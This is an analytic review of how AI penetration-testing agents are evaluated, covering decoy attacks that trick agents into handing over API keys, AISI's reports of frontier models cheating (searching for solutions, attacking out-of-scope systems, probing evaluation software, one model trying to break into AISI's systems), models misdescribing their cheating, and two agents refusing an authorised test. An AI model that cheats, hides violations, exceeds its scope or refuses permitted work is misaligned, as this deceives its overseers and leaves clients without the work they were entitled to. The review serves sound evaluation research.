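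Chen and colleagues relate the differences between the three weaknesses to the kind of evidence each one leaves. Their design can't separate the effect of evidence type from that of the agent's persistence, because the proxy falsified the SQL injection evidence every time but the other evidence only once or twice. An agent that repeated its request would have seen the true evidence for the basket and token weaknesses. The 0% doesn't measure gullibility either, because an agent that sees only refusals is right not to claim a verified weakness. The agent misleads the owner only if it then calls the login secure. All three alterations hid real weaknesses, so the experiment provides little evidence of how readily agents report false ones.

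The unaltered runs may matter more to an owner who doesn't expect deception. In those runs, the agents verified the basket and SQL injection findings less than half the time.

### A decoy that adapts to the agent

*AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, October 2026) tests the opposite deception, in which the target presents a fake weakness. The researchers built a web application with a real SQL injection weakness and a separate decoy address that ordinary users would have no reason to visit. A language model wrote the decoy's responses to fit the agent's earlier requests and the application's actual state, so the deception stayed consistent over many steps. If the agent kept probing, the responses became more promising. Eventually the decoy requested an API key, the secret code that gives the agent's own software access to its model.

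The researchers paired each of eight agents with two models and ran every pairing three times against each of four defences. An agent reached the real goal if it used the real weakness to recover a hidden string.

| Defence | Reached the real goal | Gave away its key |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 of 48 | Not applicable |
| Fixed false response | 44 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Adaptive responses, key requested after three interactions | 43 of 48 | 5 of 48 |
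| AgentTrap, key requested according to the agent's behaviour | 38 of 48 | 9 of 48 |

AgentTrap made the attacks less successful, but about four in five still reached the real goal. Its advantage over the version with a fixed schedule is small enough to be due to chance.

All nine keys came from CAI and an open-source project called pentestagent, which shares its name with the PentestAgent of the earlier benchmarks. These two agents gave away the key in all six runs with DeepSeek's smaller Flash model and in three of six with the larger Pro model. CAI's instructions tell the model to inspect responses for malicious content, but it still sent the key because the decoy presented it as another value the attack required.

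Claude Code, PentestGPT and a third agent, AIDA, all running on Claude models, recognised the request as an attempt to steal the key and refused. Strix, another of the eight agents, could not have complied because its tools run in an isolated environment with no access to the key. Isolation is the stronger protection, since it works even if the model fails to recognise the decoy.

These results concern authorised testers as well as criminals, because an authorised tester can easily run into the owner's decoys. However, Wang, Yu and Sun scored the recovered string and the stolen key but not the contents of the final reports, so it is unknown how many agents would have reported the decoy to the owner as a genuine weakness.

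### Why most accepted findings can be false

Even an accurate checker can produce a mostly false report if few of the candidates are real. Suppose an agent lists 10,000 possible weaknesses, of which 1%, or 100, are real. A checker accepts 90% of the real ones and 5% of the false ones. It therefore accepts 90 real weaknesses, but also 495 of the 9,900 false ones. Only 90 of the 585 accepted findings, about 15%, are real. In general,

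Share of accepted findings that are real = (p × a) / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

where p is the share of candidates that are real, a is the checker's acceptance rate for real ones and b is its acceptance rate for false ones.

Before any check, the odds that a candidate is real are 1 to 99. The checker is 18 times as likely to accept a real weakness as a false one (90% divided by 5%), so the odds for a candidate it accepts are 18 to 99. If a second checker is equally accurate and makes its errors independently, its acceptance multiplies the odds by 18 again, to 324 to 99. About 77% of the findings that pass both checks are then real.

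The gain shrinks quickly if the second checker shares the first one's errors. In the table, the second checker copies the first one's verdict in some share of cases and judges independently in the rest.

| Checks | Real findings accepted | False findings accepted | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Two, fully independent | 81 | 25 | 77% |
| Two, second copies 20% of verdicts | 83 | 119 | 41% |
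| Two, second copies 50% of verdicts | 86 | 260 | 25% |
| Two, second copies every verdict | 90 | 495 | 15% |

Copying in only a fifth of cases removes more than half of the improvement. The independent check also rejects 9 of the 90 real weaknesses that passed the first check.

The calculation depends as much on the network as on the checker. If one candidate in ten were real, a finding accepted by the first checker alone would have a 67% chance of being real. A valid-finding rate measured on practice machines full of planted weaknesses will therefore overstate the rate on a well-maintained network, even if the agent performs equally well on both.

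Language models share errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten models acting as judges. By the usual formula, n judges whose errors have an average correlation of r are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent judges, so these ten were equivalent to about 3.5. Adding more judges would help little, because at that correlation the formula never gives more than 1/r, or about 4.8.

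Choosing better models does not solve the problem either. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models share more of their errors if they are individually accurate, come from the same developer or use the same architecture. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of model built for making decisions. Both papers study models that grade or answer questions, so the correlation for security findings could be higher or lower.

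The scoring of ATOBench itself had this problem. Two judges that weren't told the model or condition agreed on 416 of the 450 reports, but both ran on GLM-5.2, one of the five models under test, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. Chen and colleagues also had a human security expert check all 450 final judgements without knowing which model or condition they came from, which was a better safeguard.

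Noumi and colleagues recommend that a second check use a model from another provider, a different kind of evidence, or a fixed rule about something the first model can't fake. Since even models from different providers share errors, different evidence is probably the safest choice.

### Reproduction, triage and the target's own records

The obvious way to confirm a finding is to run the attack again. Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026), in *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, had agents search about 25 web applications. The agents reported more than 200 weaknesses, each with a small demonstration attack that they had run against a local copy of the application. When people checked the reports, many were still false. (ARTEMIS also reported false findings on the university network.)

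In one case, an automated job would reveal cloud passwords when it ran, but only a developer who already had the organisation's credentials could start it. In another, an outside application had access to two users' accounts, and the agent concluded that one user could reach the other's data, but both users were entitled to the same data. Repeating these demonstrations would have given the same results every time. Reproduction can show that an effect is real, but someone still has to know whether the owner meant to allow it.

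Bajaj and colleagues sometimes repaired the suspect code and ran the attack again. If the attack still works, the agent has probably misidentified the cause. This is a stronger test than just repeating the attack because it can prove the agent's explanation wrong. In the invented firm, the equivalent would be to close the IT folder and check that the employee's account can no longer read the set-up document.

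An agent can correct itself when it sees such evidence. One agent examined the software of an embedded device and reported weak Bluetooth encryption because the code set blank keys. A person then pressed it to validate the finding. Captured traffic showed that the device's settings never activated that code, and the agent withdrew the claim. The agents also asked the researchers to buy equipment for such checks and to operate the devices by hand, so the process was not unsupervised.

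Another remedy is a triage agent, which reviews another agent's findings. In the web application study, triage agents halved the number of findings by keeping only weaknesses that a remote attacker could control. Human reviewers still found many false positives in the remaining half, and Bajaj and colleagues don't say how many real weaknesses the triage removed.

*Sifting the Noise* (2026) measured that loss on alerts from a program that scans source code. Its best triage agent, which used the 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4, wrongly dismissed 314 of 1,411 real vulnerabilities, or 22%. It missed only about 1% of SQL injections, where the path from input to database was visible in the code. It did far worse on less obvious weaknesses, sometimes dismissing them as mere advice on good practice or as already handled by a protection that did not exist. In the base-rate example, a triage agent with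 the same miss rate would leave about 70 of the original 100 real weaknesses, though a newer model might miss fewer.

Dismissing a real finding is also worse than reporting a false one, because a false finding wastes a reviewer's time but the owner never hears of a dismissed one. Using triage to rank findings would be safer than using it to delete them. In the experience of Noumi and colleagues, testing software often records an error or a blocked response as a failed attack, which makes the target look safer than it is. They want a separate verdict for cases that the checker could not judge.

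Measuring a triage agent requires a list of the target's real weaknesses, and on a realistic target that list is never complete. In *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026), Conde, Mendes and colleagues, most of whom work for the security company Ethiack, use a language model to match findings with known weaknesses. They credit each known weakness only once, so duplicates can't raise the score. A finding with no match counts as false, but it may be a real weakness missing from the list, so they have experts periodically review these findings and then rescore the agents. They also recommend combining the findings of several runs, which should improve coverage but can lower the valid-finding rate, because a real weakness found five times counts once while five different false findings all count.

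Evidence from the target doesn't depend on the agent's interpretation. In the SQL injection runs of ATOBench, a record kept by the shop would have shown that it had accepted logins that looked refused to the agent. Irregular uses planted markers for the same purpose in FrontierCyber. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* gives the example of a phone on which Irregular installs an app with a unique name. A web browser should not have access to the names of the apps on a phone. If the name appears in a model's reasoning, the model has almost certainly got past the browser's limits, regardless of what is in its report.

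The owner of the invented firm could likewise put a unique entry in the payroll database and look for it in the agent's record. A marker can confirm access only where somebody placed one, and its absence from the record does not prove that the database is secure. Server logs cover more, but they don't show whether an action was allowed, so they would not have exposed the mistake about the two users. They also help only if the agent can't alter them. Irregular combines automated checks with a scoring agent and human experts.

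### Cheating and success scores

An agent can also get the right answer by cheating. In July 2026, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported cheating in all of AISI's capability evaluations. AISI defines cheating as trying to reach the goal through a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against the rules, and does not assume intent to deceive. Common methods in AISI's cyber evaluations were searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems other than the target, and probing the evaluation software for the answer.

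All five models in the analysis tried to cheat, although AISI had not prompted them to. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. More capable models did not consistently cheat more. AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because the language model it used to look for cheating may have missed some cases.

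The agents' own accounts and written reasoning were little help in detecting cheating. When AISI asked models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time and often presented it as allowed. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, as The Decoder reports, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the violation in 40% of cases.

These rates count attempted cheating, so subtracting them from a success score does not reliably give the number of tasks solved fairly. If a model solves 60 of 100 tasks, a monitor flags 12 runs and nobody reads the transcripts, the number solved fairly could be anything from 48 to 60, or lower if the monitor missed some cheating. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing, and as far as it knows, no successful cheating has inflated its published results. That makes its cyber range results more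 trustworthy than an unreviewed score, but they still depend on reviewers recognising every shortcut. Turning off internet access on Zero Energy removed one of the most common shortcuts.

In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) traced how six models had obtained 1,056 correct hidden strings in capture-the-flag tasks. In 72.9% of cases, the record included an attack the agent had carried out. In another 10.9%, human reviewers confirmed that the agent had worked out the string by reasoning. The remaining 16.2% had neither kind of support. In one of these cases, the agent could not download the file it was supposed to analyse, called the puzzle well known and supplied the answer.

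Most of the unsupported cases were less suspicious than that. In 151 of them, the agent could read the string without an attack, while only 17 involved memory or a published solution. Reading an exposed string may break no rule, so this share is not a cheating rate and can't be compared with AISI's figures. It does show that a correct string is weak evidence of the skill a puzzle is meant to test. When Milner and colleagues counted only strings backed by an executed attack, every model's score fell by 17.4% to 22.6%, and their ranking changed. This score is somewhat too strict, because it also rejects the answers that people had confirmed as sound reasoning.

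There was no quick way to find the unsupported cases. A keyword check on the command that first revealed the string flagged 28% of the answers backed by an attack and 29% of the unsupported ones, so it barely distinguished the two. The same command can be part of a genuine analysis in one run and reveal the answer by chance in another, depending on what came before it. A reviewer therefore has to follow the whole sequence of actions and outputs, which reduces the labour saved by running the test unsupervised.

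In AISI's most striking case, a configuration error had made the task impossible. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation system. One case isn't enough to conclude that impossible tasks cause more cheating, but an agent testing a well-secured network may also have no permitted way to reach its goal.

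## A live university network: agents against professional testers

Unlike Zero Energy, a working network has everyday users and forgotten old machines. In 2025 Lin and colleagues had ten professional penetration testers and several agents search the same university network, and compared what they found. Their paper, published in 2026 at the machine-learning conference ICLR, is the most direct evidence so far on whether an agent can do a tester's job, but it covers only one network and one run of each agent.

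### The network and the testers

The network had about 8,000 machines in 12 subnets (separately addressed parts of a network). Seven subnets were open to the internet, and testers could reach the other five only through the university's private connection. Most machines ran Unix-like systems, but the network also had a few Windows computers and some embedded devices. Each tester got student-level access and the same kind of machine to attack from.

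Jones (2025), in *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals*, says the network belongs to Stanford's computer science department and calls it hardened. Jones co-wrote the study and works for Gray Swan, which sells AI security services. The university scanned for known flaws every month and set deadlines for fixing them, but "hardened" seems doubtful because each of the ten professionals found at least one critical weakness that gave them control of a system.

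The researchers paid each professional $2,000 and asked for at least ten hours of work within four days. Four of the ten had previously found critical flaws in software with 500,000 users or more.

The researchers tested six existing agents. OpenAI's Codex ran on GPT-5, and CyAgent, a research agent, counted as two because it ran once on GPT-5 and once on Claude Sonnet 4. The others were Claude Code, Incalmo and MAPTA, a multi-agent system for testing web applications. The researchers also ran two configurations of their own scaffold, ARTEMIS, for 16 hours each, but counted only the first ten hours to make the comparison with people fair.

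### How ARTEMIS divides the work

ARTEMIS first turns its instructions into a long, nested task list. A supervisor model works through the list by starting sub-agents, which are modified copies of Codex. The supervisor can read their logs, send them further instructions or stop them. A separate module writes the instructions for each sub-agent, suggesting suitable tools and restating the scope. This happens outside the supervisor's context window, which leaves more room for the plan. Up to eight sub-agents worked at once, and the average was just under three.

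When the supervisor submits a report of a suspected weakness, a triage module checks that the report is plausible, within scope and not a duplicate. It then tries to reproduce the weakness. If either step fails, the module returns the report to the supervisor with an explanation. Otherwise it assigns a severity and writes the final version.

Models often mark a job as finished long before time runs out. When the ARTEMIS supervisor does this, the software starts a new session from a summary of the work so far. One configuration used GPT-5 for everything. The other, which this report calls the mixed-model run, could also switch supervisor models between sessions for more varied ideas. It used five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with Claude Sonnet 4 running the sub-agents.

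### How the scoring shaped the ranking

Lin and colleagues scored each valid finding for its severity and its technical complexity, then added up the points:

Points for a finding = W + D + E, if the tester exploited it

Points for a finding = W + D − 0.2 × E, if the tester only verified it

W is 8 for a critical weakness, 5 for high severity, 3 for medium, 2 for low and 1 for informational. D is how hard the weakness is to detect and E is how hard it is to exploit, both on a scale from 1 to 10.

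| Tester | Valid reports | Severity points | Complexity points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional 1 | 13 of 13 | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 9 of 11 | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| Professional 2 | 8 of 8 | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| Professional 4 | 13 of 13 | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
| Professional 5 | 7 of 7 | 41 | 27.4 | 68.4 |
| Professional 3 | 7 of 7 | 39 | 26.0 | 65.0 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 6 of 11 | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
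| Professional 8 | 4 of 4 | 29 | 24.0 | 53.0 |
| Professional 9 | 5 of 6 | 24 | 24.0 | 48.0 |
| Professional 10 | 6 of 6 | 26 | 13.0 | 39.0 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 4 of 7 | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
| Professional 6 | 3 of 4 | 18 | 8.4 | 26.4 |
| Professional 7 | 3 of 3 | 13 | 12.4 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 of 7 | 13 | 10.6 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 4 of 5 | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 |

The complexity points reward technical skill, as the researchers intended, but they can make the score a poor measure of how much a finding matters to the network's owner. One professional found that anyone could read a directory of 27,000 users. This was critical but trivially easy, so exploiting it would earn 8 + 1 + 1 = 10 points. ARTEMIS found that it could reach the settings of a smart-lighting controller without logging in. This weakness was low-severity, but D and E were both 4, so exploiting it would also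 earn 10 points.

Professional 1 came first with only one critical finding, because many of that tester's other findings were technically demanding. Professional 4 found six critical weaknesses and came fourth. The instructions told the professionals to work as they normally would and give a client the best value, and did not ask for difficult attacks.

Professional 4 may also have lost second place to a counting error. The paper reports 64 severity points for Professional 4, but the findings it lists add up to 72, as if the researchers had left out one critical weakness. Everyone else's severity points add up correctly. Correcting the error raises Professional 4's total to 93.8, still just behind ARTEMIS at 95.2. If the researchers also left that weakness out of the complexity points, the corrected total would be higher than ARTEMIS's.

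The scoring doesn't penalize false reports, although the owner has to spend time checking them. A penalty of three points per rejected report would have put the mixed-model run behind Professional 2. On the other hand, Professional 1, the agent's strongest competitor, had a head start from doing a lot of reconnaissance before receiving the attacking machine.

Even so, the mixed-model run was clearly competitive with the better professionals, whatever its exact rank. It came second on severity points alone, and third on both complexity points and the number of valid reports. Its valid-finding rate of 82% is less certain, because nine valid reports out of 11 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 48% to 98%.

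### The weaker scaffolds

Claude Code, MAPTA and Incalmo found no weaknesses. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, so their results do not measure their skill. Incalmo, which had done well in the laboratory, stalled during early reconnaissance because its fixed task structure did not suit the network. Codex and CyAgent mostly reported weaknesses that a scanner could have found.

GPT-5's score depended heavily on the scaffold. It earned 53.2 points in ARTEMIS, 38.6 in Codex and 19.4 in CyAgent. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, ARTEMIS had solved 48.6% with GPT-5 and CyAgent 45.9%, a difference of about one task. Those similar scores gave no indication that ARTEMIS would do far better than CyAgent on a real network.

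Part of ARTEMIS's advantage was that it ran longer. According to Jones, Codex stopped after 17 minutes and CyAgent within two hours, while ARTEMIS was still submitting findings after eight and a half hours. Codex's score after 17 minutes was higher than the final scores of two of the professionals. The researchers did not test Codex for a full ten hours by restarting it whenever it stopped. That test would have shown how much of ARTEMIS's lead came from its supervisor and triage module and how much from running longer.

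### False reports and missed weaknesses

The professionals submitted 71 reports, of which one was false and one a duplicate. The two ARTEMIS runs submitted 22, of which six were false and one a duplicate, even though the triage module had tried to reproduce every one.

Lin and colleagues describe one error in which ARTEMIS tried a default password, received the HTTP status code for a successful request, and concluded that it had logged in. The code meant only that the server had delivered a page, which was the login form again because the login had failed. A person looking at a browser would have seen this at once. Repeating the attempt would return the same code, so a triage module that interpreted it the same way would confirm the false finding.

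ARTEMIS also could not operate graphical interfaces, so it missed one of the easiest critical findings on the network. Eight of the ten professionals discovered that they could control Windows machines without a password through TinyPilot, a device that shows a computer's screen in a web browser and lets the viewer control it. ARTEMIS instead looked up published flaws in the TinyPilot software, submitted some minor misconfigurations in the device's web settings, and moved on.

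ARTEMIS tended to submit a weakness immediately and look elsewhere, whereas the best professionals used it to get further into the network. But the professionals also lost track of leads. Professional 2 noted that a directory server was worth investigating but never returned to it. When ARTEMIS noticed the same kind of server, it could assign a sub-agent to it straight away while the rest of the search continued.

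Working without a browser helped ARTEMIS once. Six professionals logged in to a Dell server-management device that still had its default password. An older device also had its default password, but modern browsers refused to connect because its encryption was outdated, and the professionals gave up. Both ARTEMIS runs connected with a command-line tool and got in.

ARTEMIS rated the severity of its valid findings at least as well as the professionals rated theirs. In the paper's list of these findings, its ratings match the researchers' final ones in 11 of 15 cases, and the professionals' ratings match in 43 of 69.

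### The hint experiment

Lin and colleagues tested whether ARTEMIS had missed weaknesses because it could not exploit them. They chose four that professionals had found and gave the GPT-5 configuration up to two hours per attempt, with five levels of help ranging from detailed hints to only the name of the machine.

| Weakness | High hints | Medium hints | Low hints | Information only | Machine only |
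|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending forged email | Found | Found | Found | Missed | Missed |
| SQL injection | Found | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Malicious script stored in a web page | Found | Missed | Found | Missed | Missed |
| Open remote console (TinyPilot) | Missed | Found | Missed | Missed | Found |

ARTEMIS found every weakness at least once, so Lin and colleagues conclude that its main difficulty was recognising weaknesses, not exploiting them. The totals partly support this, since ARTEMIS succeeded in seven of 12 attempts with low, medium or high hints, but in only one of eight with less help.

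The pattern is too irregular to support a stronger conclusion. ARTEMIS found the TinyPilot console when it had only the machine's name but missed it with the most detailed hints. With only one attempt in each cell, luck could easily explain this. The paper is also inconsistent about this result, since its text reports that ARTEMIS found the console with medium and high hints. The SQL injection fits the conclusion least well, since ARTEMIS found it in only one of five attempts, the one with the most detailed hints.

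When ARTEMIS had little help, it often reported other, minor weaknesses on the same machine and then stopped looking. An owner who saw several findings for that machine might assume that the agent had examined it thoroughly. In an unsupervised test, nobody would give the agent hints, so a weakness that it could exploit but did not notice would remain.

### How much of the network each tester covered

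Together the ten professionals found 49 distinct weaknesses, but each found only 3 to 13, so even the best found about a quarter of the total. They submitted 69 valid reports, and much of the overlap came from two weaknesses that most of them found. At least 37 of the 49 weaknesses were therefore found by only one person each.

A standard way to estimate how much a search has missed is to divide the number of things seen only once by the total number of sightings. Here that gives 37/69, or 54%, so roughly half of an eleventh professional's valid findings would probably have been new. The older Dell device already shows that the list of 49 was incomplete.

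ARTEMIS's findings fit this estimate. Judging by their titles, at least four of the mixed-model run's nine valid findings do not appear in any of the ten professionals' lists. One of the four was a research file server that anyone could open and that already hosted malware.

A clean report from any single tester, human or agent, is therefore weak evidence that a network of this size is secure. For combining several runs, Conde and colleagues suggest tracking how many new weaknesses each run adds, and comparing runs that start afresh with runs that can use notes from earlier ones. It is easier to repeat a test with an agent than with a professional, and the agent's tendency to take a different route each time is useful when runs are combined.

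Lin and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so their results can't show how quickly such a campaign would improve coverage. Repeated runs also won't help much with a weakness that all the runs share. Both ARTEMIS runs missed the TinyPilot console because neither could use its interface. If two of the ten professionals were picked at random, the chance that both had missed it would be only one in 45.

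### What the agents cost

The GPT-5 configuration, which came seventh, cost $291 for 16 hours, or about $18 an hour. The mixed-model configuration, which came second, cost $944, or $59 an hour. Lin and colleagues compare these rates with $60 an hour for a professional, based on the average US salary for penetration testers.

News coverage has combined the better rank with the lower price, as in Security Boulevard's headline *For $18 an Hour Stanford's AI Agent Bested Most Human Pen Testers* (2025). The $18-an-hour run beat five of the ten professionals, one of them by 0.2 points.

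Cost per valid finding is a better measure for an owner. At those hourly rates, ten hours of work cost about $30 per valid finding for the GPT-5 run, $66 for the mixed-model run and $87 for the professionals. The researchers had people watch the agents, but these figures leave out that labor. If someone on a professional's salary had watched each ARTEMIS run, either run would have cost about $130 per valid finding, more than the professionals' $87. Checking the false reports would add to that. Most of the saving therefore depends on leaving the agent unattended.

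### Supervision, defences and later evidence

According to the paper, nobody steered the agents but monitors could stop any run, which contradicts Jones's claim that ARTEMIS worked "without human oversight". The monitors saw no agent leave the scope or do anything unsafe, such as locking accounts or interrupting a service. This is encouraging, but only five of the agent runs involved substantial work. Even if one run in four normally caused trouble, there would be about a 24% chance of seeing no trouble in five runs.

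The university's IT staff also knew about the test and approved flagged actions that they would otherwise have blocked. The results are a poor guide to how far an agent would get against a security team trying to stop it. This matters less for penetration testing, because network owners often tell their defenders to let a test proceed.

The professionals also worked under an artificial limit of ten hours, which left them little time to follow up what they found. Most penetration tests last one to two weeks. A longer test might have favoured the professionals who knew how to build on a foothold, or the agents, which don't get tired.

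In an appendix, the researchers say they designed a second version of the ARTEMIS scaffold after comparing the agent's approach with Professional 2's, but they don't say whether the scored runs used it. If those runs did, the agent benefited indirectly from the work of someone who had already tested the same network.

All the models date from 2025, and Help Net Security reported that newer ones have since taken over AISI's Zero Energy range in every completed run. An agent built on the newer models would probably find more on the university's network, and better control of graphical interfaces could remove one of ARTEMIS's weaknesses. It is less clear that its reports would be more reliable, since a more capable model can still draw the wrong conclusion from a server's reply.

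Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment on a live network. Later comparisons between agents and people have used puzzles. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) describes NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest with 36 challenges. About 73% of the 120 AI teams solved at least one, compared with 46% of the 958 human teams. The AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times the human teams' overall but 1.69 times among the top 5%, and the best human team beat the best AI team. This resembles the university result, where an agent beat most professionals but not the best one. However, people oversaw the AI teams, so the contest did not measure unsupervised work.

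*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) compared four autonomous agents with human teams, but the challenges were also puzzles, and each agent had up to three attempts at each one. Neither comparison required anyone to search thousands of machines for weaknesses that might not exist.

A repeat on a live network would be most useful if it ran the same agent several times, kept the usual defences on and measured side effects. According to Help Net Security, the California reviewers want evaluations to record the risk of account lockouts and service disruption, the alerts an agent sets off, and whether it restores everything it changed. Lin and colleagues watched for harm during their runs, but none of these factors affected a tester's score.

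## Tests run with and without a person in the loop

The agents and professionals on the university network worked separately, so that study can't show how much a person adds to an agent's test. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, published in July 2026, offers a closer comparison. AISI spent two weeks searching its own cloud platform for misconfigurations, using three methods that differed in how much people did and when. An agent working alone found the same serious fault as a model whose every action a researcher approved.

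### AISI's search of its own platform

AISI's researchers work on a platform of computers rented from Amazon Web Services. The tests used a staging copy of this platform, where engineers try out changes. The copy held no real data but had the same defences as the live platform, and faults found in the copy also applied to the live platform. Each attack started from an ordinary researcher's access to one machine. The aim was to gain wider permissions, reach other researchers' data or steal credentials.

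| Method | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A model reviewed the source code | Sorted its reports afterwards | The most "high" and "critical" reports, many of them overstated or not exploitable |
| An autonomous agent attacked the staging copy | Built the test beforehand | Found a five-step path to other users' data |
| A supervised model attacked the staging copy | Approved each action and followed the best leads by hand | Found the same path |

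The path let an ordinary user reach other people's work without any action on their part. AISI's engineers could follow it once they saw it, but they thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for under £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000 in tokens. Neither figure includes staff time. At the $60 an hour that Lin and colleagues assumed for a professional, £150 pays for about three hours' work, so the engineers' time may well have cost more than the model.

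Code review took the most human time of any method, although it needed almost no preparation, because only engineers who knew the platform well could separate the important reports from the rest. Some of the reported faults were trade-offs that AISI had made deliberately. For others, the code already had a protection elsewhere that the model had not checked.

The agent's success shows that it could find the path without a person approving its steps. It is weaker evidence that the two methods of attack are equally good, because AISI does not report how many runs it did or say whether the researcher already knew what the agent had found. The researcher in the supervised method also gave two kinds of help, approving actions, which makes a test safer, and following up leads, which makes it more likely to succeed.

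AISI also found that a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced system, with a sensor on each host, flagged repeated attempts to take on other credentials and some unexpected traffic. An owner who relies on alerts to supervise an agent should therefore check beforehand whether they detect agent activity.

### How tolerable permissions add up to a serious fault

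In a cloud service, every person and every program has a set of permissions, and many programs act on someone else's behalf. Suppose the invented firm moves its files and payroll to such a service and grants these permissions:

| Permission | Why the owner granted it |
|---|---|
| Employees can change the settings of the reporting program | Each team wants its own reports |
| The reporting program can request a backup and choose where it goes | Reports need a fresh copy of the sales figures |
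| The backup program can read every database | It has to copy all of them |
| The backup program can write to the shared folder | Staff collect their reports there |

Together, these let any employee set the reporting program to request a backup of the payroll database and send it to the shared folder, though none of them looks reckless alone. The backup program is allowed to read payroll, so it makes the copy, and the employee opens it. The employee sees the salaries without having permission to read them or breaking into anything. The owner could stop this at any step, for example by letting the reporting program request backups of only the sales figures.

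A reviewer who checks permissions one at a time will approve all four. If each account or program leads to ten others, there are 100,000 possible five-step routes, too many to check by hand. Software can search a map of permissions quickly, but the map has to include what each program does with its permissions. The route in the example depends on the reporting program accepting a destination from the employee, which may appear only in the program's code. *SkyEye* (2025) notes that CloudFox, an existing tool, lists the permissions and trust relationships in a cloud account but leaves a person to work out the full path. A language model can read the code as well as the permissions, and an agent can then test whether a suspected link works.

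The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a real chain of weaknesses in the code behind an important UK government service. Anyone could comment on a proposed change to the code, which is normal for a public project. A comment in a particular form started an automated job that ran part of the comment as a command. The job also had access to secret tokens that could have let an outsider tamper with the project. A safeguard covered proposals from unknown contributors but not comments. The affected team has fixed the fault.

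Whether a path is a fault depends on what the owner intended. If the employee in the example is the payroll manager, the same four permissions reveal only what the manager is allowed to see. The backup program's access to every database would look alarming in a code review, but the program needs it to do its job. Organisations often don't write such reasons down, so a model that reads only the code has to guess what the owner intended.

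This probably explains much of the difference between AISI's methods. AISI told the autonomous agent to reach information that a researcher should not be able to read, so its goal already reflected what the owner intended. The code reviewer had no equally clear test of what mattered, and engineers had to apply their knowledge to each report afterwards. But the owner's knowledge can also mislead, because an engineer who remembers why the firm granted each permission may dismiss a warning about their combined effect, which nobody considered. A demonstration that an ordinary account can read the salaries is much harder to dismiss.

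### Judging severity across nine organisations

The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the NCSC and the UK's science and technology department, ran a larger exercise with help from AISI. Teams from nine government organisations met weekly for a month and used frontier models to scan code that the government had already published. They spent £13,000 on tokens, or about £32 for each of the 407 findings they recorded.

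That price is not the cost of a valid new weakness, because other safeguards already covered some of the 407, and the Government Cyber Coordination Centre does not say how many were new or how many were critical. The teams also read code instead of attacking live systems, so the exercise resembles AISI's code review more than a penetration test.

The teams tried to reduce the sorting that had taken AISI so much time. One team ran each project through six model stages, with each stage challenging the one before. In one case, the model lowered its rating after establishing that a backup mechanism was in place. Another team ran ordinary scanners first, then had models look for ways to combine the findings into an attack. A model can therefore help judge severity, provided the material it reads includes the fact that makes a weakness harmless.

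People still made the final decisions. In the six-stage system, a team member checked every line, confirmed that the weakness was exposed and dealt with false positives before reporting the weakness further. The centre concluded that agents produce candidate weaknesses far faster than people can check them. It also concluded that the structure around a model matters more than the choice of model, but it did not run the same task with and without that structure, so this conclusion rests more on the participants' experience than on measurement.

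### The value of direction

*AutoPenBench* made the most explicit attempt to measure the effect of direction, which means telling an agent what to try next. In 2024, Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues ran two agents on the same 33 tasks, made up of the 22 practice tasks mentioned earlier and 11 based on published flaws. The autonomous agent solved 21% of them, and the agent with human help solved 64%. Both used an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

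The helper gave the agent one sub-task at a time, such as finding the target or looking for a weak setting. The agent worked on it alone and reported back, and the helper chose the next sub-task. The difference was largest on the published flaws, where the percentages in *AutoPenBench* correspond to these numbers of tasks:

| Stage reached, out of 11 tasks | Agent alone | Agent with a person |
|---|---|---|
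| Found the target machine | 11 | 11 |
| Identified the vulnerable application | 6 | 11 |
| Chose a suitable attack | 5 | 11 |
| Carried it out | 2 | 9 |
| Read the hidden string | 1 | 9 |
| Submitted it within the step limit | 1 | 8 |

On its own, the agent failed five of the 11 tasks at the second stage because it relied on the service names in its scan and didn't examine the applications behind them. When a person kept it on that stage, it failed none there. Besides helping with planning, the person also pointed out errors, as in one sample instruction telling the agent that it had exploited a vulnerability incorrectly and should correct the mistake.

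Some of the improvement may not have needed a person. After each sub-task, the software cleared the agent's working memory and kept only the report, which the researchers think helped the model focus. Testing an autonomous agent that divided the work itself and cleared its memory in the same way would have shown how much of the 43-point difference was due to the person.

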